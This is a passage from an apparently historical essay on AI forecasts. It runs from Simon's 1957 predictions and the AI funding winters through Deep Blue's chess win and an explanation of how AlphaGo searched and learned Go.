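| A computer will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". | Perhaps 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that people had posed |
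| A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". | Disputed |
| "Most theories in psychology" will be computer programs, or statements about the characteristics of programs. | It hasn't |

Simon judged his own predictions more generously. In an interview in *Omni* (Stewart, 1994, *Herbert A. Simon*), he maintained that all of them except the one about chess had come true within the ten years.

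His own words make this hard to accept. In 1994 he recalled predicting that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem", omitting that the theorem had to be new and that the computer had to discover it. The Logic Theorist had already proved old theorems before he made the prediction. For music, he cited the *ILLIAC Suite* and a later cantata, both composed with a computer at the University of Illinois, and said that several professional musicians had found them aesthetically interesting. But he had told his audience in 1957 that the Illinois computer was composing music and that a competent judge found it "aesthetically interesting". If that was enough to fulfil the prediction, he was predicting something that had already happened. On psychology, he conceded that one could "quibble about the word *most*".

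Simon admitted being wrong about chess "by a factor of four" and now expected it to take 40 years instead of ten. Counting from 1957, that gave 1997, which was exactly right, though he made this second forecast only three years earlier. He blamed the error on having expected far more people to work on computer chess. In a 1998 email to the computer scientist William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

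Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, the military research institute where Newell also worked, objected in March 1958. He sent the journal a mocking *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions.

### "Any work that a man can do"

The best-known promise of the period is Simon's statement that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He wrote this in 1960, which made the deadline 1980, though many writers date the statement to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book.

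Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), doubts that Simon meant machines with general human-level intelligence. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment, solving some unfamiliar kinds of problem, and serving others face to face. But people could keep a comparative advantage even if machines were better at everything, because it could still make economic sense to employ people where they lagged least. Simon also separated his claim about machines' abilities from his claim about comparative advantage, introducing the first with "technologically" and the second with "economically".

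A second passage from 1960, quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), supports the literal reading. Simon expected that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He thought this would leave a larger share of the workforce pushing wheelbarrows and a smaller share working as scientists and executives.

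Minsky was more cautious at first. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016. In 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his prediction was for the 1990s. He was wrong about the date, although by 2026, two generations after he wrote, machines had entered most areas of intellect.

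*Life* magazine published a more extreme promise in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have "incalculable" powers a few months later, a sequence close to Good's intelligence explosion but with a timetable.

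Minsky denied having said it and, according to histories that Muehlhauser cites, wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about, and claimed that it could travel about the moon for months. Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that the team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach. Three to eight years would also have been much shorter than the generation Minsky had allowed in print three years earlier.

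Minsky's own expectations in 1970 are less clear. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981, by which time caution had become normal. Readers of *Life* could not have known about any of these doubts. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, points out that promises about AI circulate on a huge scale in the media as well as among researchers and sponsors, so a field may have to deal with promises that its members never made.

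### How common the optimism was

In his study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concludes that some, but not all, of the first AI researchers thought human-level machines might take only a couple of decades of work. Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

However, there is little published evidence. Of the 65 forecasts of human-level AI in one collection, Muehlhauser counted only five that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971. Most early AI papers don't discuss how long human-level AI would take, and he suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about timelines. The familiar quotations may therefore reflect the views of Simon, Minsky and a few colleagues better than those of the field.

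Other experts were openly sceptical. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but said it was still possible. A Samsung phone from 2015 is nearly three million times as fast as that computer. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, said his view was close to Pierce's. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which large groups of components performed each function together.

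The first known survey dates from 1972, near the end of the optimistic period. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected a longer wait than timetables like Simon's allowed. The survey doesn't show what the same people would have answered in 1960.

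The most thorough critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1965 RAND published his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which attacked the Logic Theorist, a program RAND had helped to produce. Dreyfus described a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He argued that people use context to understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects by processes they aren't aware of, while the programs of the day followed explicit rules and searched through possibilities. Success on a simplified problem was therefore no sign that the same method would work on a real one.

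Muehlhauser read the report expecting to dislike it, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely right about 1960s methods, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree in *AI prediction case study 2* (2013), but find that he went too far. Dreyfus suggested that computers might be near their limit, and that the long-term hope lay in non-digital machines. Today's language models deal with ambiguity and context without the hand-written rules he criticised, which supports his diagnosis, but they do so on digital computers, which counts against his conclusion.

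In 1994 Simon called the story of early excitement and long disappointment in AI a myth that Dreyfus had started. He said the amount of published research showed 35 years of steady progress. But the number of papers measures effort and doesn't show whether researchers were getting nearer to what he had promised.

### Translation, Edinburgh and the Pentagon

The first large cut affected machine translation. The US military had funded this research generously, and in 1966 a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), reported on the field's progress to the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. Pierce, the sceptic from Bell Labs, chaired the panel. It found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, the government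 then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Three years before the report, Shannon had warned that the results were mediocre and that first-rate translation would require some grasp of meaning.

This is a fairly clear case of sponsors judging a field by what it was supposed to deliver. But they were judging translation, not the prospect of human-level machines, and Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline was still a year away.

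In 1973, Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, published a report on AI commissioned by Britain's Science Research Council. He approved of practical work on automation and of using computers to study the brain, but opposed ambitious research meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Russell and Norvig write that the government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI in all but two universities.

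Haigh says the council asked for the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. If so, the council had decided on the cut before it had the report's arguments. Researchers' exaggeration may still have made the cut easier to justify. Haigh cites the historian Jon Agar, who found that AI researchers had blurred the difference between narrow programs and general intelligence to turn small achievements into vast promises, and that this left them open to criticism when Lighthill insisted on the difference.

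American AI research depended heavily on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. A 1963 grant to MIT for work on "machine-aided cognition" was worth $2.2 million, according to Techopedia. In 1973, when many people were worried about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the agency from funding work that had no direct military use. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its funding. The ban applied to every field the agency supported, so the failure of Simon's predictions can't explain why Congress imposed it.

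Research on neural networks had already lost nearly all its funding, for a different reason. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple versions of these networks couldn't do certain things, and Russell and Norvig blame the loss on that result. Minsky was a leading optimist about AI, but he was criticising a rival method.

Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. Membership of SIGART, the main American society for people interested in AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, growing faster than its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery. Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Membership reflects interest rather than funding, since researchers who lost grants could still belong. Even so, a generally discredited field would be unlikely to nearly triple its following in five years. The simplest explanation is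 that a few famous laboratories lost easily obtained funding while AI spread to many other universities.

### Expert systems and the second winter

The promises of the next boom were narrower. It centered on *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from a human specialist. A "knowledge engineer" interviews the specialist, writes down rules of the form "if these symptoms are present, suspect this infection", runs them on test cases, and traces any mistake back to the rule that caused it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a former student of Simon's, said a few hundred good rules were enough to match a professional.

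Companies had evidence that expert systems could save them money. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used one called XCON to work out which components each customer's computer needed. DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved over $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and estimated its savings at $10 million a year. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

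In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, which led other governments to invest in AI. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that Feigenbaum persuaded Americans that Japan might overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain's Alvey programme restored the funding lost after Lighthill's report. In the United States, by Haigh's figures, an industrial consortium gave Doug Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million for Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge as rules. Lenat expected this to take about 2,000 person-years, or five years for a staff of that size. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles.

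Older researchers were nervous. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". In his account, scarce funding was a cause of inflated promises, and not only a result of them as in the usual story. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott said that within five years the self-driving vehicles might fail, Japan might give up, start-ups might close, and everybody might hurriedly rename their projects. Some people, he said, called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. He thought this unlikely, but it proved more accurate than most dated predictions about AI. DARPA dropped its vehicle project at the end of 1987, and by the end of the decade the market for expert systems was collapsing.

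Haigh's main explanation is commercial. Companies bought software to replace scarce experts and then had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. At $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which DEC could easily afford out of savings of $40 million. A firm with smaller savings could not afford such a staff, especially after the boom had driven up specialists' wages. General budget cuts under President Reagan and a new preference for fast numerical computing also contributed to DARPA's retreat. In South Korea, meanwhile, AI funding and publications kept rising.

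### Whether the promises caused the winters

If failed predictions of human-level AI had driven the cuts, money should have dried up soon after the deadlines passed.

| Promise | Deadline | Funding at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell's four predictions | 1967 | ARPA still generous to MIT and Stanford, though translation research had lost its money |
| Minsky, as *Life* quoted him | 1973 to 1978 | Cuts in Britain and stricter conditions at DARPA |
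| Simon on "any work" | 1980 | The expert-systems boom was beginning |
| Minsky on "a generation" | About 1992 to 1997 | The second winter had already begun |

Only the *Life* quotation matches, and Minsky denied it. Sponsors could have lost confidence in Simon's twenty-year timetable well before 1980, but there is little sign that ARPA had relied on it. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, had written in 1960 about a partnership between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little thinking of military value before 1980, and added that the years of partnership before that point "may be 10 or 500". His office gave out grants without formal competition or a list of results to deliver. Step 3 of the sociologists' mechanism, in which the promise becomes a requirement, is therefore largely missing.

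The link between missed promises and funding cuts is much easier to find in the 1980s. DARPA had told Congress what the Strategic Computing Initiative would produce, chose a vehicle as the test, and abandoned the vehicle when the work disappointed. Companies bought expert systems to save money and stopped buying them when the savings didn't appear. These promises were about products, however. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little connection to expert systems.

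Inflated promises therefore did some harm, mostly where a sponsor could compare a particular product with what researchers had said it would do. Simon's grandest claims probably damaged AI's reputation more than its budget. The field was also vulnerable, according to Haigh, because for decades it had almost nothing to sell. It relied on a few rich sponsors, so a policy change at one agency could hurt it badly whether or not anyone had exaggerated.

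Turing and Good ran less risk with their forecasts than Simon, Newell and Minsky, who named tasks that a newspaper could check within a few years and led laboratories that depended on grants. Turing allowed fifty years for the five-minute imitation game and at least a hundred for the harder version, so neither forecast could fail before the end of the century. Good's guess of 1978 was nearer, but he was predicting an upheaval in the whole of science, and no sponsor expected him to deliver it.

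The researchers did not necessarily exaggerate to get the money. The Dartmouth proposal did ask for funds, but it contains the most modest of the forecasts. Simon made his four predictions in an after-dinner speech and was still defending them in his eighties, long after he had anything to gain from pleasing a sponsor.

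## Deep Blue and the belief that chess needed general intelligence

Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion thirty years too early, but their forecast was easy to check, and many people were waiting for the result. Some believed that a machine could play at that level only if it was also intelligent in other ways.

### How chess became a test

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in March 1949, Shannon explained why he chose the game. The rules and the goal are exact, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate moves suit a digital computer. He also argued that, because people generally believe skilful play requires thought, a good chess machine would force them either to admit that machines might think or "to further restrict" what they meant by thinking.

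AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* credits Turing with the first published program that could play a complete game of chess, in 1951. He had no computer to run it, so he worked out its moves on paper.

Shannon and Turing saw chess as a convenient place to begin. Others came to treat it as a test of general intelligence, because the best human players seem to rely on judgement, imagination and a feel for the position. But a machine might find equally good moves without these.

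In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess could ever beat everyone. Programs that could beat everyone would be "programs of general intelligence", and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled that the idea had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. Hofstadter held it because the psychologist Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that strong players recognize what kind of position they are looking at and what kind of strategy it calls for, and that programs without this ability would never reach the top.

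### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue had very little of the ability that Hearst described. It grew out of Deep Thought, which Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and others built at Carnegie Mellon University before IBM took over the project in 1989. Like most chess programs, Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force.

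A player has about 35 legal moves per turn on average. A program that checked every sequence 14 moves ahead, seven for each side, would have to examine 35^14 positions, or about 4 × 10^21. Programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta search. Suppose the program has already found a move that keeps the game level and is checking another. If it finds one reply after which it loses its queen, it can reject that move without examining the other 34 replies, because the opponent needs only one. At best, this reduces the number of positions to about the square root of the total, which here is 35^7, or 64 billion.

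The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) gave a similar figure of 50 or 60 billion, and put Deep Blue's speed at about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, Deep Blue would have needed about five minutes to search that far. Tournament players have about three minutes a move, so it usually searched a little less deeply, but it followed checks and captures much further.

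Deep Blue owed its speed to special chess chips. The 1997 machine linked 30 computers with 16 of these chips each, for a total of 480. The chip took more than three years to design. It generated moves, controlled part of the search and scored positions in its own circuits.

The simplest way to score a position is to add up the values of the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Deep Blue also scored features such as the safety of the king, and its builders adjusted the weights of these features largely by hand. For the first moves of a game, it used an opening book. Grandmasters prepared part of the book, and a program compiled another part from a large collection of past games.

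Hsu thought that how Deep Blue scored positions mattered most, although people often describe its method as brute force. He reported that a single chip, slowed to between a fifth and a tenth of its speed, had beaten commercial programs 10–0. Deep Blue therefore contained a good deal of chess knowledge, which people had programmed into it.

### The matches against Kasparov

Garry Kasparov, the world champion, first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He won the match 4–2 but lost the first game, in which Deep Blue offered him a pawn for no immediate return. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, published in Time, he called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". A person would make such a sacrifice on instinct, but a machine that looks far enough ahead can find the same move by calculation.

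According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in the computer magazine *BYTE*, the 1996 machine had 256 special chips and examined 100 million positions a second, about 33 million times as many as Kasparov. After the machine lost to Kasparov that year, IBM improved the hardware and let the team change how it scored positions between games.

In the rematch in New York in May 1997, Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. The next three were draws. Deep Blue won the last game on 11 May and took the match 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov's title was not at stake, as the psychologist Christopher Chabris pointed out in *Brave New Chess World*.

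Chabris reported that the second game shocked even Deep Blue's developers. The machine had passed up a chance to win pawns and instead shut down Kasparov's counterplay, which Kasparov thought no computer would do. He hinted that a person had intervened, and asked for the records of the machine's calculations. IBM denied cheating and replied that its staff had changed the program only between games, as the rules allowed. It later published the records, but declined another match and retired the machine. Nobody has produced evidence that a person chose the moves. Analysts soon found that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position he could probably have drawn, so the machine had played less well than he believed.

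Six games are too few to show which player was stronger. If half of all games are draws, someone rated 100 points below an opponent will win a six-game match about one time in twelve. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that Deep Blue's victory doesn't imply it would have had the higher rating. In the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the best machine rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006. But the association tests programs on standard hardware, so its records don't cover a machine like Deep Blue.

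In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan complained that Kasparov had prepared badly and had not understood the machine's weaknesses. He added that this hardly mattered, because the champion was bound to lose eventually, whether in 1997 or 2007.

### Levy's bet and other forecasts

Few experts had been so sure of that in earlier decades. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. As Levy recalled in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and Michie, their host, took half of McCarthy's side.

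Levy won his bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, a program running on a large mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3.5 to 1.5.

Levy's longer-term predictions were less accurate. In about 1973, he speculated that no program would earn his own title of International Master before the end of the century, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979, after his hard-won victory, he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually become a "terrifyingly good world champion". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reproduces both remarks. Deep Thought beat him in 1989.

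Other experts remained doubtful. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a machine would ever beat the best human player. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, Dreyfus dismissed formidable chess machines as science fiction in a 1992 book, but that book was largely a reissue of a 1972 one, so the opinion may be older. Even in 1996, after Kasparov's first victory, McDermott told his students that the best players would be safe for many years. He admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997).

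Kurzweil's forecast was much more accurate. In a 1990 book, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, which attributes his success as a forecaster to his attention to the growth of computing power. Deep Blue's builders were too optimistic, since their early plans called for a machine with 1,000 chess processors that could play Kasparov by 1992.

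### What the ratings would have predicted

Chess players have numerical ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose, so anybody could have compared the programs' progress with the champion's level. Kasparov was rated 2800 in 1990, according to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014). In *ROBOT* (1998), Moravec rated the best program at 800 in 1956 and over 2700 in 1997.

The table shows the forecasts someone would have made by drawing a straight line through Moravec's starting point and the rating of the best machine at the time. In 1983, for example, a machine called Belle was rated about 2250. That was a gain of 1,450 points in 27 years, or 54 a year. At that rate, the remaining 550 points would take about ten more years.

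| Year of forecast | Machine | Rating | Average gain per year since 1956 | Forecast for reaching 2800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Belle | About 2250 | 54 | 1993 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | About 2550 | 53 | 1994 |
| 1995 | Deep Thought 2 | About 2600 | 46 | 1999 |

All three forecasts fall within four years of 1997. The first two are probably a little early because Belle and Deep Thought had American ratings, which tended to be higher than international ones. The 1956 figure is the least certain, and AI Impacts could not find Moravec's sources for it. But even if the true figure was 400 points higher or lower, the 1983 forecast would still fall between 1991 and 1997.

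Extending the trend in chess ratings in a straight line gave better predictions than most experts did, because it didn't require knowing how machines would improve. Hearst and Hofstadter asked how a program could acquire a master's judgment of a position, and saw no way it could. The ratings measured only results, so they reflected any method that worked, including one that many experts thought inadequate. Simon made a similar mistake, but was too optimistic. He expected programs to succeed by choosing cleverly which moves to examine, and said in 1996 that he had not understood how much brute force would contribute.

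Moravec attributes the programs' rise to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring, and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. That increase is about 23 doublings in 41 years, or one every 21 months. If it had been the only cause, each doubling would have been worth about 80 rating points. This steady gain per doubling, which Thorstad also noted, produces a straight line.

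Drawing such a line is easier in hindsight. Von Foerster's population formula also fitted past data well, but it failed. The chess forecast was safer because it required only another decade or so of faster chips, which engineers had good reason to expect. It also predicted only a chess rating. Someone who shared Hofstadter's premise could have used the same line to predict general intelligence by the mid-1990s, and would have been badly wrong.

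### What people made of the victory

When Kasparov lost a single game in 1996, The New York Times reported it on page A32. Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk* deplored that placement and called the event "species-defining". Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) reported that the 1997 match made front pages everywhere. Louis Gerstner, IBM's head, described it as a contest between "the world's best chess player" and Garry Kasparov. Hsu reportedly estimated that the publicity was worth $2 billion to IBM, though he was hardly a neutral judge and such figures are difficult to check.

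Many researchers thought the victory showed little about intelligence. The computer scientist Robert Levinson, quoted by UC Santa Cruz, called Deep Blue a terrific program that "doesn't know that it's playing chess" and couldn't explain why it had won. After the 1996 match, Davis had noted that it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He thought Kasparov had won that match by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak, an ability Hofstadter's book had emphasised. Kasparov's loss the next year weakened that example, but Davis had already said that his point about abstract thinking would hold even if humans lost at chess.

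Others disagreed about whether Deep Blue was thinking. In February 1996 The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quoted Simon, who said it was, because it could recognise useless possibilities and discard them. The philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator and said human intelligence requires consciousness.

Hofstadter told the same reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. McDermott later used the same comparison to argue almost the opposite. He agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as intelligent, but thought that denying it was thinking about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies. Both accepted that the machine had achieved its result by an unfamiliar method, but they disagreed about whether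 "thinking" describes the result or the method, which a chess match could not settle.

### Moving the goalposts or dropping a poor test

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Shannon anticipated it in 1949, when he mentioned that people might restrict their concept of thinking. Some AI researchers think critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it so that they never have to call a machine intelligent.

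Sometimes, though, people drop a test because they have learned that it was a poor one. A doctor who finds that a blood test comes back positive for many healthy people is right to stop relying on it. Chess was a poor test of general intelligence. If it had been a good one, Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, should have been able to do many other things that call for intelligence, but it could only play chess.

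It also matters whether critics admit their mistakes and make new claims that could be proved wrong. Hofstadter did both in 1996, when he conceded that he had misjudged chess and said that music and literature were different because they required a soul. He added that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created either at an artistic level. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes a 2023 interview in which he listed Kasparov's defeat, along with later advances in Go, translation and even poetry, as events that had undermined his beliefs. He now feared that machines would soon be far more intelligent than people. Searle had no such mistake to admit, because he had never accepted good play as evidence of a mind.

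It was reasonable to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. But people who said only that chess had turned out not to need intelligence overlooked that, having been confident and wrong about what chess required, they had reason to be less confident about which other tasks a narrow machine could not do.

### The move to Go

In 1996 Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be now that computers could nearly beat the best human chess players. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. Go became the new measure. On 29 July 1997, eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times wrote in an article on Go that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". People had earlier made the same assumption about chess.

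In the article, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study and a Go fan, said that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. A foundation in Taiwan had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion. The offer was due to expire in 2000, and programmers hoped it would be extended by another century or two.

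Go players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. They have about 200 moves to choose from on an average turn, compared with 35 in chess. According to The New York Times, a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look seven moves ahead for each side.

That difficulty alone doesn't justify a forecast of a hundred years. By the square-root rule, a search of this depth takes about 200,000 times as much work in Go as in chess. If machine speed doubled every 21 months, the pace Moravec described, machines would become that much faster in about 31 years, by 2028.

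The harder problem was scoring positions. A count of pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Experts judge this by recognising patterns, but nobody knew how to write down what they saw. David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, but it was still weak. He called brute-force searching "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and thought a program would have to play "like a person".

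Some chess enthusiasts had learned to distrust such claims. In 2002 the computer designer Danny Hillis suggested that Go might help researchers study intuition, as chess had helped them study logic and fruit flies had helped them study genetics. ChessBase's *Forget chess* replied that programmers were more likely to find a brute-force solution first, as they had in chess. In 2016, 81 years ahead of Hut's date, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by combining search with pattern recognition it had learned for itself.

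## AlphaGo and the return of high expectations

I. J. Good, who took a keen interest in Go, wrote in 1965 that programmers would have to state the principles of good play exactly or design a program that learned if they wanted a computer to play the game reasonably well. He called the principles "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". Most programmers tried for decades to write them down, but AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, learned them.

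### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives figures that imply roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go, against 10^123 in chess. Programmers already knew in 1997 that the bigger obstacle was the lack of a good rule for scoring Go positions.

From about 2006 they got round this with *Monte Carlo tree search*. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves. If Black wins 60 games out of 100, the position is probably good for Black. As the results come in, the program spends more time on the moves that are doing well. This took programs to strong amateur level, and in *Go-bot*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) still thought that randomness might finally let programs master the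 game. The method's weakness is that the quick games are full of blunders, so stones that any competent player could save may be captured in most of them.

### What AlphaGo learned

DeepMind kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The *policy network* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Silver's team first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the player's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier result.

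A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, training made the copy more likely to play the winners' moves and less likely to play the losers'. After a day of self-play, the copy beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program.

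The *value network* scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). When the team trained it on whole games between people, it memorised the games, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team fixed this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each.

### From the board to a move

AlphaGo chose each move in the following way:

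1. It turned the board into 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, recording such things as where each side's stones were and how many empty points adjoined each group.
2. The policy network gave each legal move a probability.
3. The search followed promising moves and replies until it reached a position it had not yet examined.
4. The value network scored that position, a faster and cruder policy played one game to the end from there, and the program averaged the two results. If the network gave +0.2 and the quick game ended in a win (+1), the position scored +0.6.
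5. The program used this score to update the average for every move that had led to the position, and went back to step 3.
6. When its time ran out, it played the move it had explored most often.

In step 3, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

Q + 5P√T ÷ (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average score so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the number of tries for all moves from that position. The second term directs the search to moves that the policy network rates highly and to moves it has neglected.

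Suppose, using invented figures, that the favourite move has a probability of 40 per cent and an average score of 0.10, while a strange move has a probability of one in 10,000 and the search has never tried it. After 10,000 tries, 6,000 of them on the favourite, the favourite's total is 0.13 and the strange move's is 0.05, counting its unknown score as zero. After 100,000 tries, 60,000 of them on the favourite, the totals are 0.11 and 0.16, so the program tries the strange move. If the move turns out well, its average rises and the search keeps coming back to it.

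The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had learned from self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a wider range of good moves. They also measured what each part contributed, giving every program five seconds a move. A lead of 230 Elo points means winning about 79 per cent of games.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
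| Search with quick games, neither network | 1457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program | 1929 |
| Search with both networks, no quick games | 2177 |
| Search with policy network and quick games | 2416 |
| AlphaGo with everything, on one machine | 2890 |

### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, on 5–9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo*. According to The Irish Times' *Web Log*, Mark Zuckerberg had boasted of Facebook's progress at Go a few hours earlier.

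Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. He played AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and lost 4–1. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that more than 200 million people watched.

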